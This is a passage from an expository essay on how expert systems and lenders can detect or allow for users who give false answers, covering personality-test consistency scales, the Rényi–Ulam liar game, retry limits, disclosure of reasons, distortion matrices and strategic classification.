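Statistical offices in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands treat a record as true if it passes all their edit rules, according to Kim and colleagues. This is practical, but it lets through false answers that are consistent with the others. In *Simultaneous Edit-Imputation for Categorical Microdata*, Manrique-Vallier and Reiter (2013) set out to find errors even when they break no rule. This may help with honest mistakes that produce an unusual combination of answers, but it is less likely to help against a user who chooses the most ordinary combination that gets her what she wants.

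In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) tried to measure how much damage plausible false answers can do in a medical questionnaire. The system Liu tested learns from data which question to ask next, instead of following rules that an expert wrote. One neural network picks up to eight questions, and another predicts whether the person is at high or low risk of dying within four years. The data came from 182,630 responses to an American health survey between 2005 and 2011. Liu used 50 of the survey's 1,182 items, including age, smoking, diabetes and difficulty climbing stairs.

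Liu then used six standard methods to search for altered answers that would change the prediction. The altered answers had to satisfy 247 medical constraints, such as one that allows pregnancy only for women aged 15 to 50. If an altered record broke a constraint, a program moved the answers to the nearest values that satisfied it.

Liu tested each method with seven limits on how far it could change an answer. The system scales every answer from −1 to 1, and the limits ranged from 0.1 to 2. For age, 0.1 is about three years and 2 covers the whole range from 18 to 85. Liu tried the attacks on 1,000 people whom the system had originally classified correctly. The table shows how often the least and most successful methods changed the prediction.

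| Method | Smallest changes | Average | Largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least successful (FGSM) | 18% | 33% | 57% |
| Most successful (AutoAttack) | 37% | 65% | 91% |

The figures for the largest changes are a poor guide to real consultations, because at that limit an age of 20 can become 85. Liu acknowledges that someone in a clinic would probably notice such changes and included them as a worst case. The figures for the smallest changes look more worrying, but many of the 50 items are yes-or-no questions, and a person can't move a "yes" a twentieth of the way towards "no". Liu describes no step that turns the altered values back into answers a user could select. If the attacks relied on values between "yes" and "no", the simplest check, which accepts only permitted answers, would have stopped them.

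The constraints are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Liu's examples include limits on blood pressure and a rule that people with diabetes should have raised blood glucose, but neither measurement is among the 50 items. In another example, Liu "corrects" a 25-year-old's body mass index from 18 to 22.5 because the original value was 35 and such sudden weight loss is implausible. A real questionnaire would have only the 18, which is low but possible.

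Liu gives a success rate of 97.6% for producing medically plausible answers. This is the share of combinations of method and limit, not of altered records, that passed the first check on physical limits (41 of 42). Only 35 combinations preserved the expected relations between answers, and 40 satisfied all the constraints after automatic correction.

Only 4.5% of the people in the data died within four years, so nearly all of the 1,000 test cases must have been people correctly rated as low risk. The success rates therefore mainly show how easily a low-risk person can be made to look high-risk. Someone applying for life insurance would want the opposite, and the study provides little evidence of how easy that would be.

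The attacker in Liu's tests knew everything about the system, including its networks' parameters, which few real users could know. The results show that a learned questionnaire can be sensitive to altered answers when someone searches for its weak points, but they are a poor guide to how often a real user would succeed.

The argument for the limit does not depend on Liu's percentages. When the bankrupt applicant in the credit example claims a high income, her answer is one of the permitted values, it contradicts nothing else she has said, and many other borrowers could give it truthfully. The lender could catch the lie by looking up her income, but not by studying her answer more closely.

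## Asking again, limiting retries and limiting explanations

A lender that cannot look up an applicant's income can still ask her for it twice, or ask questions that its rules do not strictly need. It can also limit how often she tries again and how much it tells her about a refusal.

Asking again helps most when the user has misunderstood a question. MYCIN could have followed its question about burn patients by asking how much of the skin was burned. A doctor who answered yes because of a scalded hand would then have given a figure too small for a serious burn, and the program could have queried it. Repeating the first question word for word would help less, because someone who misreads a question once will probably misread it again.

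### Consistency scales in personality tests

Psychologists have built this kind of repetition into long questionnaires and measured how well it works. One of the best known is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI. The MMPI-2, an edition for adults, has 567 statements that people mark true or false. University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015), a set of training slides, explains how two of the test's scales detect contradictions. One uses 47 pairs of statements with similar or opposite meanings to find people who answer at random. The other uses 20 pairs of opposites to find people who mark nearly everything true or nearly everything false. An average person scores about 50, and the publisher regards a test as uninterpretable if the random-answer score is above 80.

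A lower cut-off would catch more careless people and raise more false alarms. Pitta (2016), in *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form*, measured both effects on the versions for teenagers. She had a computer randomly replace some of the answers in 1,215 teenagers' records. The table shows how many records the older version's random-answer scale then flagged.

| Answers replaced at random | Flagged at a cut-off of 65 | Flagged at a cut-off of 80 |
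|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Half | 64.0% | 9.5% |
| All | 90.5% | 36.7% |

The top row approximates the false-alarm rate, although a few of these teenagers may have been careless. Suppose that 1,000 people take the test and 50 of them answer entirely at random. At a cut-off of 65, the scale would catch about 45 of the 50 but also flag about 61 of the other 950, so most of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. At 80, it would flag about seven of the 950 but miss 32 of the 50.

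People who give the same answer to everything are much easier to catch than people who answer at random. When Pitta replaced half of the answers with "true", the scale for fixed answers flagged 78.1% of the records even at a cut-off of 80, and when she replaced all of them it flagged every record. Someone who agrees with everything contradicts herself on every pair of opposites, while a random answerer does so only by chance. An expert system can easily create such contradictions by wording its questions so that "yes" does not always point towards the same result.

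Catching random answers takes many more questions. The newer version of the teenagers' test is about half as long, and its random-answer scale has only 27 pairs. At a cut-off of 80, this scale flagged 20.9% of the fully random records, compared with 36.7% for the older one. A consultation of a few dozen questions would not have room for even 27 pairs. Partly random records are also harder to spot on other tests. In *Development and Initial Validation of an Inconsistent Responding Scale*, Penson, Ruchensky and colleagues (2017) compared real answers to a questionnaire for young people with randomised ones. Given a real record and a randomised one, their scale ranked the randomised one as less consistent 88–92% of the time if all its answers were random, and 77–84% of the time if half were.

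These figures probably flatter the scales, because people do not answer at random in the way a computer does. *An Inventory of Problems–29 Study on Random Responding* (2019) tested a scale that counts both contradictory and unusual answers to a 29-question test. At a cut-off of 65, it flagged:

- 93% of records that a computer had filled in at random
- 83% of people who answered at random without seeing the questions
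- at most 56% of people in each of five groups who could see the questions and had instructions to answer in a random or random-like way

The false-alarm rate among honest people was 11%. People who tried to answer randomly still favored some answers. Nearly 70% of those who answered blind marked the first statement true, and across all the human groups, "doesn't make sense" got about 20% of the answers instead of the third expected from random answering.

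A high score doesn't show why someone was inconsistent. In *Prevalence of examinees screening positive on PID-5 validity scales* (2026), a study of another personality test, 4.7% of a representative sample of the general population were too inconsistent, as were 7.2% of at-risk young adults. *Inconsistent Responding in a Criminal Forensic Setting* (2017) reports 31% for criminal defendants in treatment to make them fit for trial. Some of these defendants may not have cared about the test, but severe mental illness and low cognitive ability could produce the same scores. A benefits office that treated inconsistency as fraud would risk punishing the people who found its questions hardest.

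Surveys often use quicker checks. *Detecting inattentive respondents by machine learning* describes several, including an item that instructs people to select "strongly agree". This item takes seconds to answer and exposes some people who aren't reading. It won't expose someone who is lying to get a loan, because she reads carefully.

### Liars who do not contradict themselves

To find deliberate exaggeration, the MMPI-2's publisher relies on 27 statements that even psychiatric patients seldom endorse, rather than on contradictions. In its slides, the publisher recommends concluding that a person exaggerated on purpose if she scores above 100 on these statements and below 70 on both consistency scales. Her normal consistency scores are part of the evidence against her because they rule out carelessness as the reason for her strange answers.

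Some liars do contradict themselves. A person faking depression might say that her problems get worse at bedtime and also that waking up is the worst part of her day. The 2019 study also tried a scale built from answers that were rare or contradictory among honest people. At a cut-off of 65, it flagged 56% of those whom researchers had told to fake a disorder and 15% of honest people. Because the scale combines rare and contradictory answers, the result does not show how many fakers it caught through contradictions alone.

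Preparation can help a liar avoid unlikely symptoms. In *Evaluating the performance of the MMPI-3 over-reporting scales*, which tested a later edition, students in the faking groups could consult a description of the disorder they were faking throughout the test. The scales for exaggeration missed many of the fakers, though they rarely flagged anyone else. Lying about salary on a loan application is easier than faking an illness, because the applicant only has to state a figure that many other people earn.

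### The mathematics of questioning a liar

Mathematicians have worked out how many extra questions it takes to find the truth when some answers are false. They call the problem the Rényi–Ulam game, after Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam, who proposed it independently. One player picks one of *N* possibilities, and the other has to identify it with *q* yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to *e* times. The questioner can be certain of success only if

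*N* × [C(*q*, 0) + C(*q*, 1) + … + C(*q*, *e*)] ≤ 2^*q*

Here C(*q*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *q* questions, so the sum in brackets counts the ways to place up to *e* lies. For each possibility, every placement of lies gives a different sequence of yeses and noes. Two possibilities must never give the same sequence, or the questioner could not tell them apart. So the *N* possibilities require *N* times as many sequences as the sum in brackets, and *q* questions provide only 2^*q*.

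With 16 possibilities and no lies, the condition is 16 ≤ 2^*q*, and four questions are enough. With one lie, the sum is 1 + *q*, so the condition becomes 16 × (1 + *q*) ≤ 2^*q*. Six questions don't meet it, because 16 × 7 = 112 sequences are needed and only 64 are available. Seven questions meet it exactly, because 16 × 8 = 128 sequences are needed and 128 are available.

*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a strategy that achieves this. Suppose a program has to identify one of 16 bacteria, numbered 0 to 15, and the doctor makes at most one mistake. The true answer is number 11, which is 1011 in binary.

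1. The program asks about each binary digit in turn. The doctor gets the second one wrong, so her answers spell 1111, or 15. Number 15 fits all four answers, but 7, 11, 13 and 14 each conflict with only one, so they are still possible.
2. The program asks whether the organism is one of 7 and 15. She correctly says no. Number 7 now conflicts with two answers and drops out. The remaining candidates are 11, 13, 14 and 15, and each conflicts with exactly one.
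3. Whichever of the four is right, the doctor has already made her one mistake. The program can trust her next two answers, which are enough to pick out 11.

If she had said yes at the second step, only 7 and 15 would have been left, and two more questions would have been enough to decide between them. As the number of possibilities grows, allowing for a lie adds proportionally fewer questions. Finding a number between one and a million, the problem Ulam posed, takes 20 questions if every answer is true and 25 if one may be a lie.

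Cicalese and Rossi (2017), in *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game*, explain that for any fixed number of lies, questioners can match the bound with only finitely many exceptions, but they generally need to be free to ask about any group of possibilities. Questions of the form "is it at most this number?" are not enough to match it even with one lie. An expert system in a real consultation has still less freedom in what it can ask. A doctor can report a Gram stain, but she cannot see through a microscope whether an organism is "number 7 or number 15".

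The bigger obstacle for a lender is the limit on lies. *The Local Lemma is asymptotically tight for SAT* (2010), which relates the game to problems in logic, notes that the questioner has a chance only if the lies are controlled in some way. If the rules limit only how many lies may come in a row, for example, the questioner can narrow down the possibilities but can't be sure of finding the right one.

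A user who has decided to exaggerate her income will lie every time the lender asks about it, so *e* equals *q* in the formula. The sum in brackets becomes 2^*q*, because it counts every possible set of questions, and the condition holds only when *N* is 1. The lender can therefore identify her income only if it already knew it, because her answers are exactly those of an honest person who earns what she claims.

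Asking about the consequences of an answer makes it harder for a user to lie. If she claims a high salary, the lender can ask how much tax she paid last year and use the relation between the two figures as an edit rule. This may expose a user who lies on impulse, but one who has time to look up the tax rates will give a figure that fits.

### Asking questions the rules do not need

In the credit example, an applicant who claims a high income is asked only one question. The lender could ask a second one anyway. To choose it, a designer can suppose that the first answer is false and work out which other answers would then determine the risk rating. If the applicant's income is really low, the answer about bankruptcy determines whether the risk is medium or high, so asking about bankruptcy is a sensible addition.

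Her answer would not change the result, but it would help the lender decide whose income to verify. If it conflicts with her credit report, the lender has a good reason to ask for a payslip. Admitting to a bankruptcy should not hurt a high earner's application. If the lender quietly started refusing such people, it would be changing its rules and giving later applicants a reason to lie.

Extra questions take time. Over the 24 possible cases in the credit table, the decision tree requires an average of about 1.8 questions. Asking everyone about bankruptcy raises the average to 2.5, and asking everyone everything raises it to four. The difference hardly matters with four facts, but a program that asks dozens of questions on its shortest path might ask hundreds if it tried to establish every fact in its rules.

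Long questionnaires can also cause the errors they are meant to catch. The MMPI-2, which has 567 statements, includes a separate scale of 40 rarely endorsed statements in the second half of the test. If a person scores over 20 points higher on this scale than on a similar one for the earlier part, the publisher concludes that her way of answering changed during the test, and lists fatigue as one possible reason. A consultation with an expert system is usually much shorter, but its users may be less patient.

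Extra questions will make some users give up, and those users will probably not be the ones the lender most wants to screen out. A person who has to search for an old pension statement may abandon the session, while someone inventing the figures can answer at once. It therefore seems better to add a few questions where a false answer would change the result than to lengthen the whole consultation.

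### Limiting and recording retries

When a user tries different answers to find a cut-off, she becomes the questioner in Ulam's game and the lender's program gives the replies. In the earlier example of a cut-off between $3,000 and $11,000 a month, there are 16 ranges of $500, so she can find the right one in four attempts. If the lender allowed only two attempts, she could narrow the cut-off to a $2,000 range at best.

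In principle, the lender could also mislead her by occasionally giving the wrong result, but the bound implies that this would achieve little. One false reply would force her to make at least seven attempts instead of four, and to give it the lender would have to refuse a loan it should have made or approve one it should have refused.

A better option is to reveal less in each reply. A reply of "accept" or "reject" can at best halve the number of possibilities. A rating from 1 to 24, like the one at the European bank, can in principle cut the number to a twenty-fourth, and a loan officer whose application has just failed can see from it how far the application fell short. Officers may need the rating to set an interest rate, but not when the program has rejected the application.

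Limiting retries on each application does little to stop someone who handles many applications. If the applicants are otherwise similar, one attempt on each of seven applications can reveal as much about a cut-off as seven attempts on one. A broker or loan officer handles that many in an ordinary week. Limits therefore have to apply to the person entering the answers as well as to the application, though colleagues can still share what they learn.

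Strict limits would also hurt honest users, who make typing errors and later find missing documents. It is fairer to let them correct their answers and to record the changes. A useful record has the old and new values, the time, who made the change, and the result before and after. MYCIN already stored part of this in a "history tree", which it used to explain its reasoning. As Scott and colleagues describe, the tree held every goal the program pursued, the questions it asked, the rules it tried, and why any rule had failed. If a lender kept such a tree for every attempt, a reviewer could see which rule had started to apply after a change.

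Nobody has time to read every record, so the lender needs a rule for choosing cases. A reasonable rule is to send a case to a reviewer if it first failed but now passes because of a fact that nobody has verified. The reviewer can then ask for evidence of that fact alone. This rule would have selected the loan at the European bank that passed after an officer cut the customer's recorded debts by more than half. An applicant who had typed $400 instead of $4,000 could prove the correct figure with a payslip.

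O'Leary suggested broader monitoring with intrusion-detection programs, which build up a picture of normal behaviour and flag departures from it, such as someone using a system at an unusual time of day or for an unusual purpose. He had hidden malicious code in mind as well as users. But if most loan officers adjust their figures, such a program would count these false answers as normal and flag the honest officers.

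Records also omit any practice done elsewhere. HMRC's employment tool is anonymous, so a firm can try as many sets of answers as it likes and save only the result it wants. A broker who has a copy of the rules does not need to practise. In both cases, the file contains only one attempt. Logs are therefore most useful where users must work inside one system and do not know its cut-offs, as at the European bank.

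### How much to explain

O'Leary worried that people could use a program's explanations against it, and he described two controls that some shells offered. One let the developer write an explanation that did not reveal the actual rules. The other was a "run-time" version of the program, which people could use but whose knowledge base they could not open.

O'Leary noted that a specially written explanation may also be easier to understand than a printed rule, but someone has to keep it up to date. If a developer changes a rule and forgets to change its explanation, users will get a reason that is no longer true. MYCIN instead produced its explanations from the rules themselves. Each rule combined a few standard parts from a library of about 60, and each part had a template for turning it into English, so a new rule built from those parts needed no new text.

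The main argument for disclosure is that people cannot challenge a decision they do not understand. The bankrupt applicant's file might contain someone else's bankruptcy, but if the lender says only that she did not meet its criteria, she has no reason to look for the mistake. Michigan's fraud questionnaires had the same fault, since the agency asked people to defend themselves without telling them what it suspected.

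In some places, the law has settled part of the dispute. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or her failure to reach the qualifying score. But under the official commentary, it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. A notice may give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that it was too short. This is close to O'Leary's proposal, because the applicant learns which fact mattered but not the rule or the cut-off.

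European law can require more. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a woman who was refused a phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

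The court's suggestion amounts to telling people which of their answers decided the outcome. This helps dishonest applicants too, however it is worded, because any reason specific enough to help one person find an error in her file also shows another person which answer to change.

How much harm this does depends on whether the lender checks the fact. If it takes bankruptcies from a credit report, it can explain their effect in full, because an applicant who knows the rule still cannot change the report. Explaining the effect of income is riskier if the lender accepts the applicant's figure without checking it. Even then, secrecy offers limited protection, since most people can guess that lenders prefer higher incomes. The lender would do better to give the reason and ask for a payslip if the applicant reapplies with a higher income.

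## Adjusting the rules for a known rate of false answers

A lender that cannot check every applicant's income can still allow for some false figures. If past audits show that many people who claim a medium income earn less, the lender can treat the claim as evidence rather than fact.

*Improving the Performance Stability of Inductive Expert Systems Under Input Noise* compares two ways to adjust for false answers in programs that learn their rules from past cases. Designers can train the program on data with the same rate of errors as the cases it will handle later, or train it on clean data and add an explicit measure of the errors. An expert who writes rules by hand assumes true answers and uses no training data, so the designer has to supply the error rates separately.

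### From reported answers to probable facts

The error rates go into a distortion matrix, a table giving, for each true value of a fact, the probability of each value a user might report. Cai and colleagues use this one for the incomes of users who lie:

| True income | Share of liars | Say "high" | Say "medium" | Say "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 35% | 5% |
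| Low | 20% | 25% | 35% | 40% |

Suppose that one of these users reports a medium income. Of all liars, 5% have a high income and say "medium" (50% × 10%), 10.5% have a medium income and say so, and 7% have a low income and say "medium". That makes 22.5% altogether, so the chance that her income really is medium is 10.5/22.5, or 47%. The chance that it is low is 31%, and the chance that it is high is 22%. This is Bayes' formula:

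P(true | reported) = P(reported | true) × P(true) / P(reported)

With several questions, the formula requires the probability of each combination of reported answers given each combination of true facts. The credit table has 24 combinations, so it requires 24 × 24 = 576 probabilities. Ten yes-or-no questions would require more than a million.

Jiang, Mookerjee and Sarkar (2005), in *Lying on the Web*, avoid this with two assumptions, which Thola (2012), in *Minimizing Recommended Error Costs Under Noisy Inputs in Rule-Based Expert Systems*, explains in detail:

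- Given the true facts, one reported answer reveals nothing about another. A person who invents a degree is no more likely to invent a job.
- Each reported answer depends only on the true value of the same fact. Whether a person lies about her job does not depend on her income.

The probability of a whole set of reported answers is then a simple product:

P(reported | true) = P(*r*₁ | *t*₁) × P(*r*₂ | *t*₂) × … × P(*r*ₙ | *t*ₙ)

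Here *r*ᵢ is the reported value of a fact and *t*ᵢ is its true value. The credit example now needs four matrices with 21 entries in total. When there are too many combinations of true facts to estimate, Cai and colleagues also treat the true facts as independent. For example, they assume that income is unrelated to employment.

These assumptions suit typing errors better than deliberate lies. The unemployed man in the credit example gained nothing by lying about only his job or only his degree, so if he knew the rules, he would tell both lies or neither.

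### Rebuilding the rules or correcting the answers

Jiang and colleagues proposed two ways to use these probabilities. The first, knowledge base modification, replaces the expert's rules with new ones:

1. For one possible set of reported answers, use Bayes' formula to find the probability of each set of true facts.
2. Look up the conclusion that the expert's rules give for each set of true facts, and add up the probabilities for each conclusion.
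3. Choose the conclusion with the highest total.
4. Repeat this for every possible set of reported answers, and condense the results into a new decision tree.

The other method, input modification, keeps the expert's tree and changes the answers. At each question, the program replaces the reported value with the most likely true value and follows that branch.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a liar reports a medium income, a degree, a job and no bankruptcy. With Cai and colleagues' figures for liars, the chances that these answers are true are 47%, 61%, 64% and 58%. Each reported value is more likely than any alternative, so input modification changes none of them and the expert's rules rate her low risk. But low risk is correct only if she has a high income, or a medium income with both a degree and a job. The chance of that is 40%. The chance that medium risk is correct is 46%, so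 the rebuilt rules rate her medium risk. The results differ because input modification picks the most likely value for each answer separately and ignores the chance that it is wrong, which the rebuilt rules take into account.

In the 2005 experiments, both methods produced substantially more accurate recommendations than ignoring false answers did. Rebuilding the rules worked better in most cases but took more computing. Thola, however, says that in the same experiments input modification was no better than the original rules at distortion levels below 50%. That is plausible, because if a yes-or-no answer is usually true, the most likely true value is normally the one the user gave.

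Rebuilding the rules may not change anything either. In Cai and colleagues' example, 40% of users are liars and 60% are honest. If the lender pools the two groups' figures and follows the four steps, it gets the same conclusion as before for each of the 24 sets of answers, because the false answers are too few to outweigh the true ones.

### Checking one fact to find likely liars

Cai and colleagues try to separate liars from honest users by using a verifiable attribute, a fact the lender can cheaply check against an outside record. They use bankruptcy, which appears on a credit report. In their example, 45% of liars have been bankrupt, compared with 3% of honest users. Liars who have been bankrupt deny it 89% of the time, and liars who have not been bankrupt say so 99% of the time.

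Suppose that a user denies a past bankruptcy and her credit report shows none. The chance that a user is a liar and fits this description is 0.4 × 0.55 × 0.99 = 0.2178. The chance that a user is honest and fits it is 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.582. The two add up to 0.7998, so the probability that she is a liar is 0.2178/0.7998, or about 27%. The matching record lowers the probability from 40% but does not prove that she is honest, because many liars have no bankruptcy to hide and lie about something else.

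The same calculation gives these results for 1,000 users:

| Credit report | User's answer | Liars | Honest users | Chance of a liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bankruptcy | No | 218 | 582 | 27% |
| Bankruptcy | Yes | 20 | 18 | 52% |
| Bankruptcy | No | 160 | 0 | 100% |
| No bankruptcy | Yes | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The check therefore exposes 162 of the 400 liars. The lender can use the result in two ways. With a split tree, it looks up every user's bankruptcy record and calculates the chance that the user is lying. If that chance is below a threshold, such as 50%, the program uses the expert's original tree. Otherwise it uses a "liar tree", which the designer builds from the liars' figures alone, following the four steps above.

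An applicant caught lying may still get the rating she wants. Suppose a bankrupt applicant with a low income claims a high income and denies the bankruptcy. Her credit report shows the bankruptcy, so the program uses the liar tree. That tree gives the most likely conclusion for people who gave the same answers, and it rates her low risk because 65% of the liars who claim a high income really have one.

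A consolidated tree treats the credit record as one more answer and allows for both honest users and liars. Suppose a user reports a medium income, a degree, a job and no bankruptcy, and her record agrees. There is a 73% chance that she is honest, in which case low risk is certainly right, and a 27% chance that she is a liar, in which case low risk is right 40% of the time. The probability that low risk is right is therefore 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.40 = 0.84, so the tree gives her that rating.

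This method also shows when a check would not change the conclusion. In the example, low risk is the most likely conclusion for anyone who claims a high income, whatever the credit report shows. The lender can therefore skip the lookup for those users, which saves money but leaves the bankrupt applicant's lie undetected.

### Tests with simulated liars

Cai and colleagues tested the methods on 100 randomly generated decision trees, with 10,000 simulated users in each run. They varied the share of liars from zero to 100%. They also varied the distortion of one fact from 10% to 90%, and kept it at 10% for the others. A small sample of the simulated users supplied the distortion matrices. The average accuracy was:

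| Method | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Consolidated tree | 73.79% |
| Split tree | 72.89% |
| Rebuilt rules for everyone | 71.36% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. The consolidated tree gave about 24 more correct recommendations per 1,000 users than the rebuilt rules. These averages weight every share of liars equally, including 100%, so they do not predict what a particular lender would gain. When fewer than 20% of users were liars, the split and consolidated trees were equally accurate.

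The expert's original rules beat the rebuilt ones when few users lied, and in one set of runs generally even when 70% did. The rebuilt rules choose the most likely conclusion for each set of reported answers, so if the probabilities are right, no other rules that use the same answers can be correct more often. The probabilities must therefore have been wrong. The small sample may have contributed, but the independence assumption is a more likely cause.

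Suppose that half of all users are honest and that the other half answer each of four questions falsely half the time. Any one answer is then false 25% of the time. If the errors were independent, all four answers would be true for 0.75⁴, or 32%, of users. The real figure is 53%, because the honest half always tell the truth, whereas the calculation treats every user as equally likely to lie.

Cai and colleagues repeated the test with a decision table of 15 yes-or-no facts derived from real credit card applications. The consolidated tree always did better than the split tree, which generally did better than the original rules. The original rules again mostly beat the rebuilt ones when there were few liars. Because the lies were simulated, the test shows that the methods can handle realistic rules, but not how they cope with the lies that real applicants tell.

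The later journal version, *How to Deal with Liars?* (Cai, Jiang and Mookerjee, 2017), reports the same ranking for accuracy. It also reports that the rebuilt rules were sometimes less accurate than the originals.

### When some errors cost more than others

A lender usually loses more when a borrower defaults than when it turns away someone who would have repaid. The split and consolidated trees therefore have cost-based versions, which choose the conclusion with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely one.

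The cost table in the 2012 paper seems to have its rows and columns swapped. It puts the cost of rating a high-risk customer as low risk at 20 and the cost of the opposite mistake at 100, although the text describes the first mistake as potentially much worse. With those costs, the liar tree would rate everyone low risk, but the published cost-based liar tree rates nobody low risk. The costs make sense the other way round:

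| True risk | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Medium | 45 | 0 | 28 |
| High | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Suppose a known liar reports a high income, a degree, a job and no bankruptcy. The chances that she is truly low, medium and high risk are 75.6%, 21.2% and 3.2%. The expected cost of rating her low risk is 0.212 × 45 + 0.032 × 100, or about 13. The expected cost is about 9 for medium risk and about 21 for high risk. The program therefore rates her medium risk, although that is correct for only about a fifth of the people in her position.

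The 2012 paper did not test the cost-based versions. In the 2017 experiments, the cost-based consolidated tree always had the lowest costs and the cost-based split tree the second lowest.

Thola tested cost-based versions of the two 2005 methods. He used randomly generated rules with five yes-or-no facts and three possible conclusions, and simulated 10,000 cases at each level of distortion. In the main test, error costs ranged from 0.1 to 10. The table shows the average cost per case.

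| Answers that were false | Original rules | Rules rebuilt for accuracy | Rules rebuilt for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 1.05 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 1.22 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 1.22 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.40 | 0.36 |

Rebuilding the rules to minimize cost reduced the average cost by about three-quarters compared with rebuilding them to maximize accuracy. Correcting the answers to minimize cost reduced it by only about 10% at most, compared with correcting them to maximize accuracy.

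The saving from the cost-based rules is less impressive when compared with a program that ignores the user's answers. If the three conclusions were equally common, a program that always gave the one with the least costly errors would have an average cost of about 0.37. The cost-based rules did clearly better than that when most answers were true, but hardly any better at 50% distortion. In Thola's test with credit card data, their average cost stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 however many answers were false, which suggests that the answers had almost stopped affecting the result. A lender might save money with such rules, but applicants could reasonably object to filling in a form that had so little effect on the decision.

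*Tuning expert systems for cost sensitive decisions* describes a simpler adjustment for programs that use certainty factors. Its algorithm uses past cases to choose the certainty threshold for accepting a conclusion that minimizes the expected cost of errors. This reduced costs significantly. The method does not change the rules or answers, and the designer does not need to know who lies about what.

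### Where the error rates come from

Cai and colleagues propose that the lender verify every answer from a sample of users. Anyone with at least one false answer counts as a liar. This means checking income, employment and education for everyone in the sample, even though the method is meant to avoid such checks. The expense may be reasonable if the lender can use the results for thousands of later applicants.

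The sample has to be large, because some rows of the matrix describe few people. In the example, 40% of users are liars and 20% of liars have a low income, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 80 low-income liars. If 25% of them claimed a high income, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points.

Mistakes in the audit would make liars and honest users look more alike. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* gives a formula for the effect of mislabelled cases. If 90% of the people who give a certain set of answers are liars, and the audit mislabels 10% of the liars and 10% of the honest users, it would label 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them as liars.

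The example also contradicts itself. A liar is by definition someone who gives at least one false answer, but if the lies are independent, the published figures imply that about 13% of liars answer all four questions truthfully.

Even an accurate matrix can go out of date. A recession might give more applicants something to hide, a clearer question might reduce honest mistakes, and users who learn the new rules might adapt their lies. The 2012 simulation could not reveal this problem, because the sample came from the same users as the test.

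Thola treated the true level of distortion as unknown. When no answers were false and all errors were weighted equally, the rebuilt rules were still wrong in 38% of cases, and the method that corrects answers was wrong in 31%. The original rules would have made no errors. Bayes' formula would have reproduced them if the matrix had correctly shown no distortion, so these errors came from correcting for false answers when there were none.

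Research on other kinds of distortion has reached similar conclusions. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) studies text classification when censorship or inflated information changes how common each class is. It concludes that there is "no hope" of matching the ideal classifier for the undistorted population unless the distortion rates are known or can be estimated. *Adversarial classification* (2018) notes that estimates from clean data no longer apply directly once an adversary alters the inputs, and proposes modelling what the adversary is likely to do.

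A lender might update its estimates from ordinary records instead of repeating the full audit, but it would have to separate lies from real changes. If more applicants report having a job after the lender starts asking for one, some may be lying and others may have found work. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) offers a method for this and tests it on partly simulated data in which loan applicants misreport their employment. The method estimated the rate of false reports accurately, while simpler methods that ignored genuine changes or other influences were biased in various cases. This rate is only part of what a distortion matrix requires.

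### Honest users whose answers look doubtful

In Cai and colleagues' model, honest users never make mistakes and credit reports are always right, so a single mismatch proves that a user is lying. Suppose instead that 1% of honest people who have never been bankrupt have someone else's bankruptcy on their credit report. With the original 40% of liars, a mismatch would flag about six honest users and 160 liars in every 1,000 users. If only 2% of users were liars, it would flag about ten honest users and eight liars. The lender would then be wrong about more than half of the people it thought had denied a bankruptcy.

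With the threshold at 50%, honest users with no bankruptcy get the expert's original rules, because the estimated chance that they are liars is 27%. If the lender lowered the threshold to 25%, all of them would go to the liar tree. The same would happen at the 50% threshold if more than about 64% of users were liars. In either case, an honest applicant with a medium income, a degree and a job would fall from low risk to medium risk.

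An honest user who admits a bankruptcy is in a worse position. Bankruptcy is so much more common among liars in this example that a user who admits one has a 52% chance of being a liar, which is enough to send her to the liar tree. Suppose that she also has a medium income, a degree and a job. The expert's rules rate her low risk, and so does the liar tree that aims for accuracy. But with the costs in the table above, the cost-based liar tree rates her high risk. If she had denied the bankruptcy, the same tree would have rated her medium risk, even though her credit report would have proved that she was lying. Only about three users in 1,000 would be in her position.

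## Rules and penalties for users who adapt

Applicants who learned how the liar tree works would adapt their lies to it, and the lender's distortion matrix would go out of date. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who know the rule and change what they report in response. The designer works out which answers people would give under each possible rule, then chooses the rule that gives the best decisions from those answers.

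An early paper, *Induction over Strategic Agents* (Boylu, Aytug and Koehler, 2010), showed how to learn a rule from past cases while allowing for self-interested people who alter their characteristics to get a better result. The standard model, from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), is a game with two players. Jury, the institution, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant, the person it will judge, sees the rule and may change her facts before Jury applies it. Each change has a cost, which both players know. Jury's decision counts as correct only if it is right for the original facts, so accepting an unqualified person because she changed her facts is a mistake.

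Suppose that a person's true facts are *x* and that presenting the facts *y* instead costs her *c*(*x*, *y*). If acceptance is worth *b* to her, she chooses the *y* that maximises

benefit(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

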